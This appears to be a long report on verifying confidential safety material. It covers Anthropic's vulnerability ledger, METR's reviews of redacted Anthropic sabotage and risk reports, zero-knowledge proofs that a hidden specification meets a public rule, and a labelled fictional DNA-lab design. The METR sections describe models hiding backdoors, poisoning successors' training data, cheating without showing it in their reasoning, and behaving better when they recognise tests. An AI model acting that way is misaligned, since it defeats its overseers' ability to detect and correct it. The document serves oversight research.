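He did not say how many of the 178 findings from his June count Anthropic had opened. Single cases are easier to check, because an opened card shows when the maintainers received the report. The c-blosc2 maintainers received theirs on 27 March, and Anthropic says it opened the card on 17 August, 143 days later and 53 days past the 90-day limit. The maintainers had fixed the flaw in March, so they did not need the extra time.

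Anthropic announced on 16 November that it would give maintainers another 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws already past the disclosure deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快*, a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic will begin publishing those still unfixed on its dashboard on 1 January 2027.

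The extra time is defensible because publishing an unfixed flaw can harm everyone who uses the software. But Anthropic set the deadline, missed it and then extended it, and outsiders could only count the late entries and complain. Maintainers who have received a report can at least publish the flaw themselves. With a confidential safety specification, there may be nobody outside the authority who could do that.

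### Shorter deadlines from January 2027

The same announcement shortened the deadlines for new reports.

| | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait after a patch before full details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Contacting an outside coordinator if maintainers do not reply | After 30 days | After 15 days |

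Anthropic's reason was that secrecy now protects users for less time. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as saying that a flaw one model can find "is increasingly likely to be found by another". Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, is also moving to a 30-day deadline, in stages up to 2028. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned that Google's change would put more pressure on maintainers until they "burn out and give up".

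The conflict Garrity noticed remains. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still promises details after the deadline or a patch, whichever comes first, but also says Anthropic will generally wait after a patch before publishing full details. Anthropic can also publish later if it finds "a compelling security-related reason". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the policy will not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's automatic scanner. Once maintainers have a report, its hidden entry shows a security firm's severity rating if a firm has reviewed the finding. Without that rating, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at Anthropic has reviewed the finding, and so whether it has a deadline.

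### Errors that outsiders found

Garrity found several mismatches by comparing Anthropic's figures with one another and with public catalogues.

- The dashboard gave 421 fixed flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed.
- The ledger's main list contained 82 CVE identifiers, and its separate CVE list contained 70.
- A FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had announced in April, CVE-2026-4747, was missing from the ledger in June.

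The first gap may have a partly innocent explanation, since Anthropic can know about a patch before it opens the entry. That does not explain the second gap, because both lists were public. Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw. Garrity had also noticed that the Ghost entry lacked its CVE number, which now appears on the surviving page, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*. His posts may have prompted these changes, though Anthropic does not say so.

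He was less convincing when he questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings its security firms reviewed were real, on the grounds that the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody else had already reported it, and it withdraws some entries only because it has edited them, so the crossed-out hashes can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

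People who had read the reports could say more about their quality. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. Garrity recounts that one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms were much closer to Claude, giving exactly the same rating in 88% of the 1,868 cases in the November data. The ratings next to hidden entries come from Claude and the firms, so they may be higher than those the maintainers will give.

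### Why the totals fell

On 2 November, three of the dashboard's totals were lower than a month earlier: findings reported to maintainers, findings maintainers had acknowledged, and findings Anthropic had reported directly. Anthropic explained that many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings. It marked them as duplicates and stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn.

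Outsiders could not have noticed this sooner. Two reports of the same flaw have different identifiers and usually different wording, so their hashes are unrelated. The number of entries can therefore overstate the number of flaws even when nobody is trying to mislead.

The hashes stay in the ledger, so anyone who saved the October version can count how many entries have become duplicates and compare that with the fall in the totals. But if Anthropic marked a finding as a duplicate before publishing its description, readers cannot check that it was one, because the entry does not link to the finding that replaced it. Anthropic could fix this by showing the surviving entry's hash beside each duplicate. Readers could then compare the two descriptions if Anthropic eventually published both.

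## Redacted AI safety reports and the outsiders who read the full text

Outsiders could count the late entries in Anthropic's ledger, but someone has to read a hidden document to judge its quality. AI developers have begun to publish redacted versions of reports on the dangers of their own models and let named outside reviewers read the full text.

Most public examples involve Anthropic and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be.

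### Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of sabotage by two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, at "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a backdoor in code or poisoning its successor's training data. The report describes the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might impose later.

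METR received a draft on 20 August with the planned redactions marked. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what METR staff saw over the next two months.

| Material | What METR saw | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Full text | Text with each redaction marked |
| Samples from earlier tests of the models' behaviour | Unredacted samples | Anthropic's summaries |
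| METR's checklist of assumptions | Anthropic's answers | Only the questions |
| Interview with an employee | The conversation | METR's brief comment on it |

The checklist asked Anthropic to confirm facts that METR's judgement would depend on. One item concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training punishes a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Checking the report against a hash could not have revealed this mistake.

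METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, and it found no substantial inconsistencies in that person's account. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power, and it had to assume that Anthropic was answering many other questions in good faith.

### Whether the redactions mattered

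Anthropic removed technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how they differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. It said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR confirmed that the missing passages fitted these reasons and that Anthropic had marked every gap. Hashing each paragraph separately, as in the scheme for redacted court documents, would also expose an unmarked gap, but it would not show whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

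Two of the removed items were material to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more effective compute Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The other was the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about both to the public version, and METR agreed that the rest should stay secret.

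METR concluded that the risk was low for both models, but its conclusion about Opus 4.1 relied on the redacted information, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. The final review listed three significant and nine minor disagreements, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

Anthropic invited METR to do the review. A mutual nondisclosure agreement let the company read the text before publication, but the company changed nothing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work. But AI companies give it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

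### Harsher reviews in 2026

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. They said they would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Their main objection was that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. They were "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests.

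This report had five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. None of the five redactions had much influence on METR's conclusions.

Private correspondence had more influence. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and the answers led it to drop or soften several objections. Readers can see which objections changed, but not always why. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed, and said the results had probably overstated the model's skill. METR reported that this made it slightly less worried about that skill and slightly more worried that other experiments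 in the report had undetected flaws.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and relied instead on METR's own tests and the model's public record.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40% and someone who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Five people initially chose higher answers. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

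Anthropic disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR judged the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

### A speed-up of just under two

In November 2026 METR published a review that depended much more on hidden evidence. It had spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

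METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. The report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Rodriguez says METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers.

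Both statements can be true, but readers of the public report could not tell whether the hidden figure was 1.97 or 1.1. A zero-knowledge proof that it was below two would have left them just as uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock market launch that it had crossed the threshold.

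Outside critics could argue only about the evidence Anthropic had left in. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that one model, Mythos, had benefited from a much larger training run, and that without this one-off jump the published test scores showed a speed-up of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were the part readers could see but not METR's main reason. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on part of the result, but checking it against public data convinced him. Outsiders could not check the 80% estimate in the same way, because Anthropic had removed most of the reasoning behind it.

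### How much the developer controls the verdict

The terms of METR's reviews have varied a good deal.

| Review | What METR could read | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Full report, internal material, written answers | Read it before publication and changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage, March 2026 | Full report and private answers | Could veto it; METR reworded one minor point |
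| Automated research, spring 2026 | Private supplement and answers | Could veto it; removed nothing |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal report only | Could veto or redact it; removed nothing |
| Research speed-up, November 2026 | 11 weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact anything non-public; removed most of the key evidence |

A veto can affect what a reviewer writes even if nobody uses it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check and made only minor edits in response to its comments.

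Several AI developers took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR considered the pilot's terms an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports to companies for approval. But a company could still drop out silently before approving the use of its private information. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without any public note.

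In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to new terms for a METR team inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The November review did not use these terms, because it had begun earlier under a separate arrangement.

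### What the law lets developers remove

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model. A developer may remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

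New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 gave state officials a right to read the full text, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| Rules | What the public sees | Who may read the full text | How long the developer keeps it |
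|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Redacted documents, with reasons | No outsider has a general right to | Five years |
| New York, RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | Redacted safety protocol | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request | While the model is in use, plus five years |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The European AI Office, unless national security law forbids it | At least ten years |

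California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and could presumably demand the full text of a redacted report in a lawsuit. But the law does not require developers to publish a hash of that text, so if a developer produced it four years later, nobody could show that it was the original. A salted commitment in a public log would solve this with little effort.

SB 53 doesn't require anyone independent to read the full text. Illinois's SB 315 deals with independent audits, which could fill that gap if the auditors could see the redacted passages and publish their findings.

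### Tests with secret questions

When a government agency tests an AI model for nuclear risks, the developer may know little more about the results than the public. Since February 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic said in its 2025 report on the release of Claude Opus 4 that the NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

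In a related project, the NNSA and Anthropic used a list of warning signs from the agency to build a classifier, a program that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. They tested it on several hundred artificial prompts, which avoided giving users' conversations to the government. Anthropic publicly reported in August 2025 that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. An outsider would need the prompts to repeat the test.

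National AI institutes have published more. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute reported that several models had answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It kept the questions private and identified the models only by colour, so readers could not tell whose models they were. Later that year, it and its US counterpart published joint reports on two named models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

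A named reviewer of a classified safety specification would need a security clearance, which the government grants and can withdraw. If the government had also signed the specification, it would be choosing its own critics. Even so, officials with clearance can be effective critics, as the inspectors general were of FBI surveillance.

### Choosing and trusting a reviewer

Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026) reports that since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its managers, has been able to request reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report. METR conducted its reviews of that report under its own arrangements with Anthropic.

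Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that reviewers should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

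METR doesn't have that conflict, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to continue its work, and its embedded staff now work beside the people they assess. It published disagreements throughout 2026, which is some evidence against capture, where a reviewer comes to share the interests of the organisation it reviews. But that evidence comes only from reviews that Anthropic allowed.

A reviewer that holds several companies' secrets is also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, trying but failing to reach internal data. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

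Even an honest and careful reviewer may be wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that society cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she explains that AI companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that the science of losing control of AI is still young. Scripps News reported some disagreement among METR's staff about the November findings.

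A formal safety specification should be easier to review than a company's forecast of risk. Two competent logicians who read the same text should agree on whether it exempts the signer's own systems, and if they disagree, they can point to the exact line. It would also help if different parties chose the logicians, for example the authority and its critics in parliament. But the logicians could not tell from the text alone whether a secret list of dangerous DNA sequences is complete. That takes a biologist's judgement, which the public would have to trust much as it trusts METR's.

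## Proving that a hidden specification meets a public requirement

The authority can publish a requirement and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden specification is at least as strict. For questions of pure logic, this proof can replace the assurance of a logician who has read the secret text.

Nobody can prove that a secret promise to "take reasonable care" is at least as strict as a public promise to "avoid undue risk", because the wording doesn't define exactly which behaviours are allowed. A formal specification does, so "the hidden rule is at least as strict as the public rule" becomes a mathematical statement that may have a proof.

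### Strictness as a formula

Let S be the hidden specification and P the public requirement. S is at least as strict as P if P allows every behaviour that S allows:

for every behaviour b: S(b) → P(b)

When a specification meets a requirement, computer scientists say it refines that requirement. Suppose an AI system controls a pump that gives patients a drug. The public requirement is that no dose exceeds 100 units. The signed specification sets a stricter limit of 80 units, which the manufacturer keeps secret.

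The usual way to prove refinement is to show that its opposite is impossible. If S were not at least as strict, some behaviour would satisfy

S(b) ∧ ¬P(b)

meaning that S allows it and P forbids it. For the pump, this would be a whole-number dose d with d ≤ 80 and d ≥ 101. Together these give 101 ≤ 80, which is false, so no such dose exists. Logicians call a formula with no solution unsatisfiable. If the hidden limit were 120, a dose of 110 would satisfy both conditions, and the authority could not prove the formula unsatisfiable.

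The argument mentions the number 80, so the authority cannot publish it and has to prove in zero knowledge that it exists.

### Checking a proof line by line without reading it

*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) presents ZKUNSAT, a protocol that does this for Boolean formulas, in which every variable is either true or false. These formulas can represent a number by using one variable for each binary digit. For a smaller pump with doses from 0 to 7, x, y and z can be the digits worth 4, 2 and 1. The public ceiling is 5 and the hidden limit is 4.

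- A dose breaks the public ceiling if it is 6 or 7, so x and y are both true.
- The hidden limit rules out 5, 6 and 7, which gives two clauses: "not x or not y" and "not x or not z".

A method called resolution takes two clauses that disagree about one variable and merges what is left of them.

1. "Not x or not y" and "x" give "not y".
2. "Not y" and "y" give an empty clause, which can never be true.

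Reaching the empty clause proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. In ZKUNSAT, the prover commits to every clause and shows in zero knowledge that each step uses clauses from the formula or from earlier steps, that each merge is correct, and that the last clause is empty.

To check a merge, the protocol turns clauses into polynomials. Each possible item in a clause gets a number. Say that "x" is 1, "not x" is 99, "y" is 2 and "not y" is 98. The clause "not x or not y" becomes (X − 99)(X − 98), and "not y" becomes X − 98. Step 1 is correct if

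- "not x or not y" divides (X − 98)(X − 99), the result times the polynomial for "not x";
- "x" divides (X − 98)(X − 1), the result times the polynomial for "x".

The prover supplies commitments to the missing factors, and the protocol compares the two sides of each equation at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree 300 can agree at 300 points at most, and the protocol picks from about 3.4 × 10^38 points, so a false equation has almost no chance of passing.

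Luo and colleagues tested this on computers with 64 gigabytes of memory. They proved in under five minutes that several Linux and Windows device drivers could not reach an error state. Their largest successful proofs took about three hours, and an attempt with 600,000 steps ran out of memory. They also sampled 814 tasks from a software verification competition and found that 804 had proofs no larger than those they had tested. But these proofs cover only a fixed number of repetitions of each loop in a program, so they cannot rule out an error that appears after more repetitions.

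The verifier learns the number of steps in the proof and the length of its longest clause. These could reveal something about the hidden specification, since a rule with ten exceptions probably needs a longer proof than a rule with none. The authority could hide the difference by padding every proof to a standard size. Luo and colleagues padded test proofs to chosen sizes by adding copies of existing clauses.

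### Proofs about whole numbers

Turning every number into binary digits makes formulas long. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, handles whole numbers directly, so the pump's 80 and 101 could appear as numbers in the committed proof. The system works like a small processor whose instructions are dozens of inference rules, including one that combines inequalities as in the argument above.

In Luick and colleagues' tests of ZKSMT, the hardest of the ordinary software checks took 39 seconds. A proof of 200,000 steps took about three hours, and larger ones ran out of memory. They also tried the obvious alternative of running an ordinary proof checker inside a general-purpose zero-knowledge system. That took an hour and 51 minutes for a proof of six steps, compared with two seconds for ZKSMT. In exchange for speed, ZKSMT reveals the number of steps in the proof and how many times it uses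 each rule. An outsider could therefore tell, for example, that a hidden specification involves arithmetic.

ZKSMT could not yet handle arrays, or formulas containing quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). A specification might need quantifiers to express a rule such as "for every alarm there is an operator who can stop the machine". *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) extends the ZKUNSAT technique to Boolean formulas with quantifiers.

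Proof assistants, the programs in which mathematicians write formal proofs, can express far more. Luick and colleagues describe zkPi, a system that checks proofs from the proof assistant Lean in zero knowledge. It covers induction and complex data types, whereas ZKSMT aims at speed on large, simpler proofs. In *Proof verification by polynomial Fingerprinting*, Prunescu (2025) proposes using polynomials to check such proofs. This could also work in zero knowledge, but Prunescu warns that complete verification is still very slow.

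### When the formula itself is secret

ZKUNSAT is mainly used to hide the proof of a public formula. With a confidential specification, half of the formula is secret too, which gives a dishonest prover a new way to cheat. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, point out that the prover could add the clauses "q" and "not q". The formula would then contradict itself, and the proof would succeed whatever the other clauses were.

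In this setting, a company sells a secret circuit design to a buyer who has a public description of what the circuit should do. Three checks protect the buyer.

1. The buyer sees the public half and confirms that it states the right requirement.
2. The seller proves that the hidden half has at least one solution, so it does not contradict itself.
3. The seller proves that the two halves share no variables except the circuit's inputs and outputs. Otherwise, the hidden half could simply declare that the public half's error signal is always off.

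These checks do not seem to stop a seller from committing to a formula that describes the circuit for a single input. The buyer would find out when the seller opens the commitment at the end of the sale, but an authority may never open a confidential specification.

A trick like this works only if the formula in the proof differs from the rule that people rely on. If chips enforced the committed formula exactly, a self-contradictory specification would make them refuse every program, which would be useless but not dangerous. If the chips instead enforced a text that somebody had translated into the formula, the authority would also have to prove that the translation was faithful. Luo and colleagues left that problem open for secret programs.

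The protocol by Shen and colleagues is slow and reveals the approximate size of the hidden circuit. Checking one component of the AES encryption standard took 83 minutes, or 29 minutes with a shortcut that reveals more about the proof's structure. That component replaces one byte with another, so it has only 256 possible inputs, and anyone who had the circuit could test them all in a moment.

### Rules about what happens over time

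Some requirements concern sequences of events, such as "the pump never keeps retrying forever". *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a secret system meets a public requirement of this kind. The system meets the requirement if the requirement allows every possible history of the system, which is the refinement formula again. A hidden specification can take the place of the secret system if it is treated as a machine that may do anything the specification allows.

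The method uses a certificate that assigns a number to each state of the system. The number never rises, and it falls whenever the system takes a step that must not repeat forever. Since the number cannot fall below zero, the step can happen only a limited number of times. For a pump that gives up after three attempts, the number could be how many attempts remain.

One version of the method handled systems with about 4,000 states within two hours. Another, for systems written in a restricted form, handled systems with about two million. Using the second version, proving that a connection protocol does not wait forever took about a minute, and checking the proof took ten seconds.

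However, the certificate is public, and in the pump example it would reveal the number of attempts. Berrang and colleagues warn that a public requirement or certificate can reveal the whole secret, no matter how strong the cryptography is. They leave open how to choose safe ones.

A series of individually harmless requirements can reveal a hidden specification, just as repeated queries can reveal a secret blocklist. If critics could ask the pump's manufacturer to prove that its limit is at most 50, then at most 25 or 75 depending on whether it did, seven questions would be enough to find any whole-number limit from 1 to 100.

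### Proofs that everyone can check

A public log needs proofs that strangers can check years later. ZKUNSAT, ZKSMT and the circuit protocol are interactive, so the prover and one verifier must exchange messages throughout. The verifier holds a secret number that stops the prover from changing its commitments. Anyone who knew this number could fake a proof, so nobody else can trust a recording of the exchange. Each sceptical organisation would need its own session with the authority, which might last hours and require a large computer on both sides.

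The proofs by Berrang and colleagues avoid this because the prover produces a single file. *ZK-ProVer* (Ke, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does the same for Boolean formulas. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026), this makes checking much quicker, but creating the proof can require ten times as much memory. That seems a good trade for a log where one authority creates the proofs and thousands of readers can check them.

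Karthikeyan and colleagues also reduced the memory ZKUNSAT needs. With 32 gigabytes, the original could handle 220 of 510 proofs from a standard set. It used much of that memory to store a clause for every small step, so they grouped the steps into chains of 16 and stored only the last clause of each chain. They padded short chains to the same length so that the grouping would not reveal the proof's structure. This version handled about 62% more proofs.

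| System | Largest example reported | Time | What the verifier also learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKUNSAT (Luo and colleagues) | 64,000 steps, with clauses of up to 2,887 items | 3 hours 6 minutes | Number of steps, longest clause |
| ZKSMT (Luick and colleagues) | 200,000 steps | About 3 hours | Number of steps, uses of each rule |
| Circuit checking (Shen and colleagues) | 1.6 million steps, for an 8-bit multiplier used in cryptography | 2 hours 46 minutes | Number of steps, longest clause, approximate circuit size |
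| Checks over time (Berrang and colleagues) | About 2 million states | Within 2 hours | The public certificate |

Steps in different systems are not equivalent. None of these tests involved an AI safety specification. The pump's dose limit would need only a few steps, and so would a cap on a training run's computing power. A specification that used a neural network to recognise harmful text would almost certainly be far too large.

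### Letting trusted hardware read the text

Attested hardware is a processor that signs a statement of which program it ran. It could be used to check a hidden document, such as a confidential specification, with less computation.

1. The authority and its critics agree on a checking program and publish its code.
2. The authority loads the program into a protected area of the processor, then gives it the hidden specification, the salt and the public requirement.
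3. The program checks the specification and salt against the log entry.
4. It checks whether the specification allows anything that the requirement forbids, and outputs only "yes" or "no".
5. The processor signs the answer together with the log entry, the requirement and a hash of the program.
6. Outsiders check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compare the program's hash with the code they agreed to.

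The program in step 4 can be an ordinary proof checker running at close to normal speed. Attested hardware could also run a check that has no formal proof, such as an AI model searching a prose document for exemptions, but the public would then have to trust the model's judgement.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this kind of hardware for AI safety benchmarks. Auditors and users could verify that a model complies with a standard, while the developer's model and any sensitive data stayed private. Checking a hidden specification is similar, with the specification in place of the model.

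The result is only as reliable as the hardware. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that its approach depends on the hardware's suppliers. It cites BadRAM, an attack that uses memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Someone who controls the machine can use one address to interfere with data that the processor protects under the other.

Tampering with the computer that runs the check is an especially awkward problem for a confidential approval. If the authority uses its own computer, the party under scrutiny can most easily tamper with it. If a critic runs the check, the authority risks exposing the secret specification. The two sides could put the computer in a room that neither can enter alone, or repeat the check on processors from two manufacturers. A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem because the prover cannot forge one by tampering with its own computer.

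### Exceptions outside the requirement

Either kind of check can catch a secret exception that breaks the public requirement P. Suppose the pump's hidden specification S allows 120 units when a request carries the code 7731. S then allows a dose of 110 with that code, but P forbids it, so the proof fails even though nobody outside knows about the code.

But the public requirement covers only single doses. The hidden specification could allow 90 units every five minutes, which is 1,080 units an hour and might kill the patient, and the authority could still produce a valid proof that the specification meets the requirement.

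Outsiders can add requirements as they think of dangers. One of the most useful would forbid special treatment for the signer, by requiring that the specification give the same answer whoever makes a request. The authority would prove that no request r and senders i and j satisfy

S(r, i) ∧ ¬S(r, j)

so nobody can get permission for something that the specification refuses to someone else. This needs two copies of the hidden formula, which makes the proof larger. It also leaves room for an exception that depends on the date or on a code in the request. To exclude those, the authority would have to list everything the specification takes into account and prove that nothing else affects its answers, and the list might be secret too.

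A hidden rule can also be too strict. A pump that never gives drug meets every ceiling, so patients would want a second public rule, Q, describing doses that the specification must allow. The authority would prove two refinements, that S allows everything Q allows and that P allows everything S allows. For the pump, Q might allow doses up to 20 units and P doses up to 100 units.

For DNA screening, the public requirement could be that the authority's secret list contains every sequence on a published list of well-known hazards. Proving this would show that nobody had removed one of those sequences, but not whether the secret list covers less well-known hazards.

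### Whether the requirement and the model are right

Someone also has to confirm that the public requirement means what people think it means. In _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE (2026)_, AI agents translated a theorem into Lean. Lean could check the proof, but not whether the formal statement matched the theorem in the original paper. One of the original paper's authors and the team behind the translation therefore read the statement, and every definition it relied on, to make sure the translation had not weakened the conclusion or added an assumption.

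Outsiders can tell what a public requirement guarantees only if its definitions are public too. If the requirement limits a "dose" and the hidden text defines a dose as one stroke of the pump, the limit means very little.

The hidden text may also include assumptions about the world. Suppose the specification allows one unit of the drug per kilogram of body weight, and the hidden world model includes the assumption that no patient weighs more than 90 kilograms. The authority can then prove that no dose exceeds 90 units, which is below the public ceiling of 100. A patient who weighs 120 kilograms could still receive 120 units. Any nurse could point out the mistake if the assumption were public. When it is secret, outsiders can't tell from the proof that it exists, unless the authority must also prove that the specification meets the ceiling without hidden assumptions.

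## A worked design for logging a confidential AI safety specification

A proof that a hidden specification meets a public requirement covers only what the requirement mentions, so an authority that wants outsiders to trust the specification has to offer other checks too. The following example combines several such checks in one log. The authority, people, dates and chips are fictional, and nobody has built such a system.

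The Synthesis Safety Board approves specifications for chips in automated DNA laboratories, where an AI system designs DNA sequences and sends jobs to a synthesiser. The synthesiser's chip blocks any job that breaks the specification. Version 7 of the specification has 240 clauses, but the Board can safely publish only 40 of them, because the other 200 describe dangerous sequences and the ways people might disguise them.

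### The log entry, field by field

The entry for version 7 starts with a public header.

| Field | Content | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Synthesis Safety Board, Ministry of Health, University of Tarn | Ask each one why it signed |
| Date | 4 March 2030 | Compare it with other events |
| Device class | DNA synthesisers, model K | Find out which machines obey the specification |
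| Version replaced | Version 6 | Notice a missing version |
| Ground for secrecy | 200 clauses: hazard-revealing | Dispute the ground |
| Opening date | 4 March 2040 | Complain if the Board misses it |
| Named reviewers | R. Lindqvist, J. Adeyemi, M. Sato | Look for their verdicts |
| Clause root | 5e0c…91af | Check any clause that the Board opens later |

US officials already have to record most of this. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires each classified document to show who classified it, their agency, a brief reason, and when the secrecy ends. The public cannot see these markings because they are on the document itself, whereas the Board's log publishes this kind of information without the document.

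Below the header, the entry gives the 40 open clauses in full. They include:

- Clause 1: The chip runs a job only if all 240 clauses allow it.
- Clause 6: The chip refuses every job if it has not reached the log for 24 hours.
- Clause 23: The chip records each refusal and keeps the record for five years.

Under clause 1, a hidden clause can add refusals but cannot cancel an open clause, so outsiders know the minimum the chip will enforce even without a proof about the hidden text.

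For each hidden clause, the entry contains a salted hash:

hash = H(salt ‖ clause number ‖ clause text)

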